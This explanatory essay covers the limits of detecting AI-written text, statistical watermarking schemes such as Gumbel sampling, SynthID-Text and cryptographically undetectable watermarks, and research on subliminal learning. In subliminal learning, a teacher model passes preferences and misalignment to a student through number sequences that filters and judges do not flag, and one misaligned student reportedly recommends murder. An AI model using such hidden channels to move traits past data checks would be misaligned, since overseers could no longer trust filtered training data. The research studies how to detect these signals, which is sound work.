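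Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but apply it to collections of texts, such as the thousands of posts on a social media account that may all have been written by a machine. If the posts are independent draws from one source, the TV between a human-written collection and a machine-written one approaches 1 as the number of posts grows, however small it is for a single post. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), also calls the earlier conclusion pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the available texts.

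The two results are compatible because they concern different amounts of evidence. A teacher with one short essay has no collection to examine. Even with a collection, detection works only if human and machine text still differ in some way. Chakraborty and colleagues expect they will, because human writing is so diverse that a model is unlikely to match it exactly.

They also tested pairs of texts, using news and encyclopaedia passages by people and by GPT-2, an early language model. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 for single texts to 0.97 for pairs. Accumulation can't explain the whole rise. If 0.73 were the best possible AUROC for one text, TV could be at most 0.46 for one text and 0.71 for two independent texts, which would limit the AUROC for pairs to 0.96. One possible other cause is that the single-text classifier missed some of the evidence.

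### From 51% to 95%

Suppose the two sources are equally likely and the best possible accuracy on a single text is 51%. The number of texts an observer needs to identify the source depends on whether a few of the texts reveal it outright or every text gives weak evidence, the two extreme cases described earlier.

If 2% of texts reveal the source and the rest are useless, an observer with n independent texts has no revealing one with probability 0.98ⁿ and then has to guess. The accuracy is

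1 − ½ × 0.98ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at 114 texts.

If every text instead points to the right source with probability 51%, the observer's best rule is to choose the source that most texts point to. The correct source's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of texts, n, while random variation grows only as √n. Accuracy is approximately Φ(0.02√n), where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve, and reaches 95% at about 6,800 texts. With 50.05% accuracy per text, the observer would need about 2.7 million.

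The *Chernoff bound* gives a guarantee for any pair of sources. The optimal error for one text is the sum over all texts of the smaller of ½P₁(x) and ½P₀(x), where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of text x under the two sources. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than a weighted geometric mean of them, so for any α between 0 and 1,

e ≤ ½ρ, where ρ = Σ P₁(x)^α P₀(x)^(1−α).

The probabilities of independent texts multiply, so the sum ρ for one text becomes ρⁿ for n texts. Hellman and Raviv use this to show that the optimal error after n texts is at most ½ρⁿ when the two sources are equally likely. If the two distributions differ, ρ is below 1 for every α strictly between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks exponentially as n grows.

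With the revealing texts, ρ is 0.98 and the bound is exact. With the faint hints, the best choice is α = ½, which gives ρ = 2√(0.51 × 0.49) = 0.9998. The bound guarantees 95% accuracy after about 11,500 texts, which is more than the 6,800 needed. No pair of sources with a single-text accuracy of 51% has a larger ρ at α = ½, so about 11,500 independent texts are enough for any such pair.

Chakraborty and colleagues state that the best detector requires on the order of 1/TV² texts. A number on that order is always enough, but it is not always required. When 2% of texts reveal the source, 57 texts give an AUROC of 0.95. When only 0.2% do, about 575 texts give the same AUROC. The number needed grows tenfold, while 1/TV² grows a hundredfold.

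Information gives a limit in the other direction, a minimum number of texts. If the texts are independent once C is known, then

I(C; X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ I(C;X₁) + … + I(C;Xₙ).

To prove this, we write the information on the left as the entropy of the whole collection minus its entropy given C. The first term is at most the sum of the texts' separate entropies. The second equals the sum of their separate entropies given C, because the texts are independent given C. Subtracting gives the rule.

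By Fano's inequality, 95% accuracy requires at least 0.71 bit. That takes at least 36 texts at 0.02 bit per text, and about 2,500 at 0.0003 bit.

| Single texts at 51% accuracy | Minimum from the sum rule | Texts needed for 95% | Guarantee from the Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% reveal the source | 36 | 114 | 114 |
| Every text gives a faint hint | about 2,500 | about 6,800 | about 11,500 |

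Rényi had also claimed an exponential bound on the remaining uncertainty H(C|X), but Hellman and Raviv found a case where it fails. In an adapted version of their example, one author writes only short posts and another writes short and long posts equally often. After ten posts, the optimal error is 0.05% and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.0056 bit, which is numerically about 11 times the error. This ratio keeps growing with more posts, so no constant multiple of the error bound can bound the uncertainty for every number of posts.

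All these numbers depend on the texts being independent. Posts by one account often share a topic, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that such dependence can increase the number of texts required. In the extreme case, 6,800 copies of one post carry no more information than one copy.

The optimal rule also requires knowing how both sources write. Suppose a detector flags 51% of machine-written posts and 49% of an average person's posts, but 51% of one person's posts. After 6,800 posts, the majority rule would have a 95% chance of misclassifying that person as a machine, and more posts would make the mistake more likely.

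### A key that steers the words

A model's owner can make detection much easier by adding a *watermark*, a statistical signal in the text that a detector can find with a secret key, K. To study the watermark separately from the differences between human and machine writing, let C now be 1 if the text comes from the watermarked model and 0 if it comes from the same model without the watermark.

A watermark is *distortion-free* if, averaged over all possible keys, the watermarked model produces each text with the same probability as the unwatermarked model. Such a watermark can be detected only with the key.

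The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a well-known scheme of this kind while on leave at OpenAI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he describes it as replacing some of the model's randomness with the output of a *pseudorandom function*, a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without it. The scheme generates text as follows.

1. The model assigns a probability p to every candidate for the next token.
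2. The pseudorandom function takes the key and the last few tokens, and assigns each candidate a number R between 0 and 1.
3. The program chooses the candidate with the largest value of R^(1/p).
4. It adds this token to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose the model gives "kennel" a probability of 0.75 and "lawn" a probability of 0.25. If the function assigns them 0.5 and 0.4, their values are 0.40 and 0.03, so the program writes "kennel". If it assigns 0.3 and 0.9, the values are 0.20 and 0.66, and the program writes "lawn". *TextSeal* (2026) gives an equivalent rule that adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the probabilities, which is why the scheme is called Gumbel watermarking.

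The exponent 1/p ensures that a candidate with probability p wins with probability p. If R is uniform, then S = R^(1/p) is below a given s with probability s^p, so its density at s is p × s^(p−1). The other candidates' values are all below s with probability s^(1−p), because their probabilities add up to 1 − p. Multiplying this probability by the density gives p. Integrating over s from 0 to 1 gives the probability that the candidate wins, which is also p.

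To detect the watermark, the owner recomputes R for each token in the text, which requires the key and the preceding tokens but not the model or the prompt. In ordinary text, R is unrelated to the choice of token and averages ½. In watermarked text, a token that had probability p has an average R of 1/(1 + p), because candidates with a high R are more likely to be chosen.

For example, suppose that a text has 100 tokens and the model was choosing between two equally likely candidates each time. The average R is then about 0.5 without the watermark and 0.67 with it. A detector that flags averages above 0.59 is wrong for fewer than one text in 1,000 of either kind. By Fano's inequality, the text carries at least 0.99 bit about C to someone with the key. Without the key it carries nothing if the numbers are truly random and no number is used twice:

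I(C;X) = 0, but I(C;X|K) ≥ 0.99 bit.

Even the Bayes-optimal classifier with unlimited computing power is exactly at chance on a single text. The key plays the same role as a person's occupation in the example of surgeons and teachers.

Aaronson's scheme can reuse its numbers within one text. When the last few tokens repeat, the function assigns every candidate the same R as before, so the program tends to repeat its choice. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) found noticeable distortion when they asked for a list of 20 movies, where the same short sequences of tokens tend to recur. Their scheme instead shares a long list of random numbers with the detector and uses a new part of it for each token. They prove that a single text has exactly the model's distribution as long as the list is longer than the text.

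The key is useful only if the model could have produced a different token. If a token has probability 1, its average R is ½ with or without the watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect 35-token texts from two models even after random changes to 40–50% of the tokens. But with Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, they could detect only about a quarter of the responses at a 1% false-positive rate, because the answers were more predictable.

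### Texts that share a key

Comparing watermarked texts can reveal their source even when each text alone reveals nothing. Suppose a prompt asks for a coin toss, and the ordinary model answers "heads" or "tails" with equal probability. With a fixed key, the watermarked model always gives the same answer. To an observer who doesn't know the key, both answers are equally likely from either model, so seeing one answer doesn't help identify its source.

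A classifier that sees two answers from the same model can do better than chance, because the watermarked model's answers always match, while the ordinary model's match half the time. A mismatch rules out a watermark, and a match raises the probability of one to two thirds. The optimal accuracy is 75%, and the pair carries 0.31 bit of information about which model wrote it. With ten answers, the optimal accuracy is 99.9%.

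The separate amounts of information add up to zero for any number of answers, but the answers together do carry information. The sum rule fails here because it requires the texts to be independent given C, and the shared key makes them dependent. As with the picture that was the exclusive-or of two concepts, testing the parts separately misses the information in their combination.

Longer texts have the same problem. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that Gumbel watermarking with a fixed key always gives the same completion for the same prompt. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, call a scheme *weakly* distortion-free if it preserves the distribution of one text, and *strongly* distortion-free if it preserves the joint distribution of any number of texts. They prove that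 no scheme that reuses keys can be strongly distortion-free. Such a scheme could preserve the joint distribution only by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged for each key, which would leave no signal to detect.

The researchers generated 100 watermarked responses to each of 1,000 prompts and compared their average quality scores with those of the ordinary model. On one measure of summary quality, the average for a prompt typically differed by 0.043 between the Gumbel-watermarked and ordinary models, and by 0.006 between two runs of the ordinary model. This sevenfold increase could arise without the watermark making the summaries worse. If all 100 watermarked responses to a prompt were identical, their average would vary as much as a single response, which would make the typical difference about seven times larger.

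An owner could avoid reuse with a new key for every text, but detection would then require trying many keys. If one key has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, trying 1,000 independent keys raises the overall rate to 63%. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead start each text at a random place in their list, and *Mark My Words* (2023) also describes this remedy. With a list of 10,000 numbers and texts of 100 tokens, two texts use overlapping parts of the list about 2% of the time. A dozen texts will probably include at least one overlapping pair.

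A classifier trained without access to the key may learn to recognise the watermark's effects if all texts share one key, because the training examples contain evidence about that key. If every text has its own key, the examples contain no evidence about the next text's key.

### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind designed for large production systems, chooses tokens with a method called *tournament sampling*. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri and colleagues (2024) explain how to combine the watermark with a common technique for speeding up text generation, with negligible extra computation.

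In a one-round tournament, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's ordinary distribution. A function that depends on the key and the preceding text gives each possible token a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the program breaks ties at random. Averaged over keys, the first and second draws are equally likely to win, and both came from the ordinary distribution, so the winner has that distribution too.

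The owner can recompute the scores later. A token from ordinary text scores 1 half the time. The winner between two different candidates scores 1 three quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When the program draws the same token twice, that token scores 1 only half the time, as in ordinary text, so predictable text is also hard to detect with this method. SynthID-Text uses several rounds, with new scores in each, to get more evidence from every token.

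*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes a version with two-way contests that preserves the distribution of each single token. That alone doesn't establish that a whole response, let alone a collection of responses, has the ordinary distribution, because the scores can repeat when the context does. A classifier at chance on individual tokens would miss any pattern this repetition creates.

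### Chance for every feasible classifier

A company that watermarks millions of responses needs a short key it can reuse, and it may also want customers to be unable to tell the watermarked model from the ordinary one. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) achieve both by assuming that the observer has limited computing power.

They define a watermark as *undetectable* if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original. The program may send both models any prompts and choose each prompt after seeing earlier responses. "Efficient" means the program's running time is at most some polynomial in λ, a number that sets the level of security and equals the length of the key in bits. The program's advantage over guessing must be *negligible*, which means it eventually falls below each of 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and so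 on as λ grows.

Their method treats the text as a sequence of binary digits. It generates the first digits with true randomness and adds up −log₂ p, where p is the probability of each digit it produces. Once the total reaches λ, it uses the digits so far as a label for the response. For every later digit, a pseudorandom function takes the secret key, the label and the digit's position, and returns a number u between 0 and 1. The method writes 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise writes 0.

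The label gives practically every response new numbers, because with λ = 128, the chance that any two of a million responses to one prompt share a label is around 10⁻²⁷. The detector can find the label in the text itself by trying each possible beginning in turn. For each one, it adds up log₂(1/u) for every later 1 and log₂(1/(1 − u)) for every later 0. The expected total for watermarked text exceeds that for ordinary text by the entropy, in bits, of the model's choices.

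The final construction in this work uses the label as well as the key and the token's position, so that its numbers don't repeat in every response. Wu and colleagues classify the work as a scheme that uses only the key and the position, but that describes a preliminary version.

The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient program could recognise the watermarked text. Someone could then test whether an unknown function was pseudorandom or truly random by using it to generate text in place of the watermark's pseudorandom function and running the program on the result. The program would recognise the text as watermarked if the function were pseudorandom, but not if it were truly random, because the text would then be practically indistinguishable from ordinary text. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient program can tell from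 a truly random one.

This depends on pseudorandom functions, which exist if and only if *one-way functions* do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers generally assume that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) gives another undetectable construction, which also relies on an unproven cryptographic assumption.

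The outputs depend strongly on C. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the ordinary model has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely continuations after a given label. The watermarked model's continuation depends only on the key, so it has at most 2¹²⁸ possible continuations. The ordinary model produces one of these with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁷². An observer with unlimited computing power but no key could list them all and check whether the continuation in a single response is among them. This classifier would almost never be wrong.

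So the optimal accuracy is almost 100% and the mutual information is almost 1 bit, but every feasible classifier has an accuracy negligibly different from 50%. Trying all the keys at a rate of a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

The guarantee is much stronger than a chance-level score from a logistic probe, because it covers every efficient classifier. Processing the outputs first can help a logistic probe, but efficient processing doesn't help here, because combining it with an efficient classifier gives another efficient classifier. Any efficient method of estimating the mutual information would likewise have to give practically the same answer for watermarked and ordinary text.

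But it protects only against observers without the key. If the company publishes the key, anyone can run the detector on texts already in circulation. For responses with enough entropy, accuracy then rises from chance to near certainty, although the texts haven't changed.

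## Training data that transmits a trait its filters do not detect

A distortion-free watermark cannot be detected without its key. Ordinary model outputs can also carry a signal that most readers miss, and the closest thing to a key is a copy of the model that wrote them. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of another, the *teacher*. The student can acquire a trait of the teacher from data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, *subliminal learning*, in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2026, under the title *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

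### A preference for owls

In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences, trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on them and asked the student about its preferences. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students whose teacher had no favourite.

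The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. In another version, the teacher was *misaligned*, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The student still became misaligned, even though the filter removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from a student's reply to a user who had "had enough of my husband".

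van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with the original code and models that anyone can download. Their procedure was as follows.

1. A system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) tells the teacher to love an animal.
2. The teacher writes 30,000 continuations of short number sequences.
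3. A filter rejects anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train the student on those 10,000, without the teacher's system prompt. A control student trains on numbers from a model with no such instructions.
5. They ask each student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

The general result also held for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, and the effect was larger for politicians than for animals. Donald Trump was named in about 0.06% of the control student's answers and in about 78% of the answers from the student whose teacher had been told to love him.

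### Looking for the trait in the data

According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Cloud and colleagues also searched the data for the trait. They asked other language models to judge the data, and they put hundreds or thousands of the examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait without training. Neither method identified the trait.

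"Chance" is not quite the right word for these results, because chance accuracy requires a fixed set of answers with known frequencies, and a judge asked to name an unknown preference has no such set. Naming the owl is also harder than telling the owl-loving model's numbers from the control's, so a judge that fails at the first task might still succeed at the second.

In their reproduction, Van der Weijden and colleagues ran the easier kind of test by training a logistic-regression probe to separate a panda-loving model's sequences from control sequences. The probe's AUC was 0.53, and they concluded that the two kinds were "not meaningfully separable".

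That conclusion is too strong. If the test used 2,000 new sequences of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.009, and an AUC of 0.53 would be more than three standard errors above chance. If the true AUC is 0.53, the best possible classifier is at least 51.5% accurate, and each sequence carries on average at least 0.0007 bit of information about its source. That is very little, but the student trains on 10,000 sequences. If the probe's scores follow bell curves, summing them over about 950 sequences would identify the source with 95% accuracy.

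A filter has the same limitation as this probe, because it judges each item separately. Each list of numbers can be harmless on its own while the whole collection slightly favours some numbers, and training combines thousands of these small differences. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that these frequencies matter. It replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw from the distribution of the teacher's first numbers. This removed the teacher's choices about which number should follow which, but kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in three variants of Pythia-160M, a small open model.

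Checking the meaning of each item more carefully may not help either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a trait transferred through paraphrases that had passed a strict faithfulness check. Preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

### From the student back to the data

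A trained student can serve as a test of its dataset. Let C be whether the teacher had the trait, with both values equally likely, let X be the whole dataset, and let B be the student's behaviour. The information that the dataset and the behaviour carry together can be divided in two ways:

I(C;X) + I(C;B|X) = I(C;X,B) = I(C;B) + I(C;X|B).

Once X is fixed, the student depends only on its starting model, the training settings and random choices such as the order of the examples. If none of these depends on C, then I(C;B|X) = 0. The last term on the right can't be negative, so

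I(C;B) ≤ I(C;X).

By the *data-processing inequality*, the student's behaviour can't carry more information about the teacher than the dataset does. If an observer can tell the two kinds of student apart with 90% accuracy, then by Fano's inequality their behaviour carries at least 1 − h(0.9) = 0.53 bit about C. The dataset must carry at least that much too, even if every judge who read it found nothing.

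Given the rates in the *Nature* experiment, 90% seems modest. If every student with an owl-loving teacher says "owl" 60% of the time and every control student says it 12% of the time, one answer identifies the kind of student with 74% accuracy and provides 0.19 bit of information. An observer who asks many questions would rarely be wrong.

The argument also holds if the student moves away from the trait, because a reliable drop reveals the teacher as well as a rise does. In the reproduction, Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did. A change in the form of the answers would also reveal the teacher. About half of the Qwen students' answers in the animal experiments were no longer valid one-word replies, compared with about 1% for the control.

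However, an accuracy of 90% has to hold across many datasets, not just many students. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students per animal, all on the same 10,000 sequences. Two datasets from one teacher would produce slightly different students, so agreement among those five could be an accident of the sample. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that generating a new dataset changed the result much more than retraining on the same one. They used six datasets for most experiments and still found the effect for several animals.

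The data seem to carry information about which animal the teacher was told to love, not only about whether it had special instructions. A comparison with the control teacher can't separate the two, because that teacher had no special instructions. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers told to love other animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues describe the rates at which those students named the animal in question as near zero for all but one or two animals.

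### Why the starting model matters

Transfer occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why. It outputs the number u + v, and the strength of its preference for owls is u. Both weights start at 0. A developer gives the teacher a preference for owls by raising u to 1, which also raises the number it outputs from 0 to 1.

The student is trained to match the number. Because u and v affect the number equally, gradient descent changes them equally and stops when each is ½. The student's liking for owls has risen to ½, although its training data never mentioned owls.

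Now suppose that another student also writes u + v, but its preference for owls depends on a third weight, w. It learns to write the same number, and w stays at 0. The data gave both students the same information, but only the first developed a preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result for teachers that a developer has fine-tuned from the student's starting model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, summarise it as showing that subliminal learning is to be expected in that case. The reasoning is simplest for small changes and a squared-error loss. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs shift by JΔ. A student with the same starting weights, taking one small gradient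 step to match them, moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If Δ was a small gradient step on some loss, such as a penalty for not loving owls, then to a first approximation the student's step can't raise that loss. If the student starts from a different model than the teacher did, it has a different J, and the overlap between its step and Δ can have either sign.

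The calculation gives a direction but not a size, and the overlap can be zero. It also assumes that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the language-model experiments use random samples of text. It doesn't cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, because the two have the same weights.

Hu and colleagues give a separate argument for that case. For each system prompt the starting model could have, its expected log loss on the teacher's data is the entropy of the teacher's outputs plus the divergence between the teacher's distribution and the model's. The divergence is zero for the prompt that produced the data and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With unlimited unfiltered data, the starting model could therefore be used to identify the teacher's exact instructions.

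*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict each other's data with *steering vectors*, directions that shift a model towards a trait when added to its internal activity. A model's own vectors improved its predictions of number sequences it had written under the corresponding trait. But OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting sequences written by Qwen, another open model. A judge from a different model family may therefore fail to detect a signal that the student will learn from, so a tester should at least try the model that the developer intends to train.

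That isn't enough if other models will also train on the data. Hu and colleagues describe a method that selects pairs of better and worse answers from existing preference data according to how well each pair agrees with a hidden prompt. Training on the selected data made five models more sycophantic or more misaligned, and four of them were unrelated to the model that made the selection.

### How the trait gets across

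Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tokens become entangled, so raising a model's probability of "owl" also raises its probability of an unrelated number such as "087". According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect persisted after they removed the entangled tokens, which counts against this explanation. Schrodi and colleagues instead found the signal at a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that hiding these *divergence tokens* during training mostly removed the transfer.

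Blank and colleagues suggest that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they reversed the student's change along its own vector, more than half of the effect disappeared. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tested in Qwen, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and none of the four transferred.

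Hadley and Gultepe found a conflicting result in two other models. When they trained only a steering vector on numbers from a prompted teacher, the trait did not transfer reliably, but it transferred well when the teacher was steered instead. They think the signal depends on accidental connections in the weights. When they added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This supports their view, but they tried only one way of adding noise.

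### A student that learns nothing

If a student acquires the trait, the data must have contained information about it. The data may also contain that information when the student doesn't acquire the trait, because the inequality puts no upper limit on I(C;X).

Subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues saw none in this model, and Hu and colleagues saw very little. Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 sequences instead of 10,000 and used different settings, and their students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

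Most of these experiments use *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls as the rank increases. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models, and none with plain gradient descent, which lacks the automatic step-size adjustment that developers normally use.

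Whether a test detects the trait can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a wolf-loving model, using a system prompt that introduced Qwen as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. A tester who used Qwen's usual prompt or none at all could easily have passed the dataset as clean.

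Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA and an unstable channel for transmitting behaviour. In the reproduction, Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait or task. These are good reasons to doubt that every distilled model inherits its teacher's traits, but they are not evidence that the data are clean, because if even one training method recovers the trait, the data contained the information.

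Hu and colleagues demonstrated this directly with SALVE, a method that searches for a system prompt that helps the starting model predict the dataset. SALVE first optimises a list of vectors in place of the prompt, then asks the model to put those vectors into words, and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. For Qwen, 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the teacher's animal. When GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed prompts instead, none of 20 named the animal. SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had barely changed the students trained on them. These datasets did produce subliminal learning when Hu and colleagues altered the training, for example by updating only the vectors that represent each token.

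Their measurements also suggest how strong the signal is for a reader with the right model and prompt. Across four animals, Qwen's log loss on new sequences averaged 0.74 bit with its usual prompt and 0.59 bit with the teacher's prompt. Averages this low make sense only per token. The difference of 0.15 bit adds up to about 6 bits over a 40-token sequence, which would multiply the odds in favour of the owl-lover or cat-lover by about 70. A few very revealing sequences may account for part of that average. Even so, such a reader could learn far more from one sequence than the logistic probe did from similar data.

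SALVE can also fail. It was much less reliable when the researchers steered the teacher instead of prompting it. In about a third of those runs, the search considered a prompt that named the animal but rejected it, sometimes because a more generic prompt predicted the data better.
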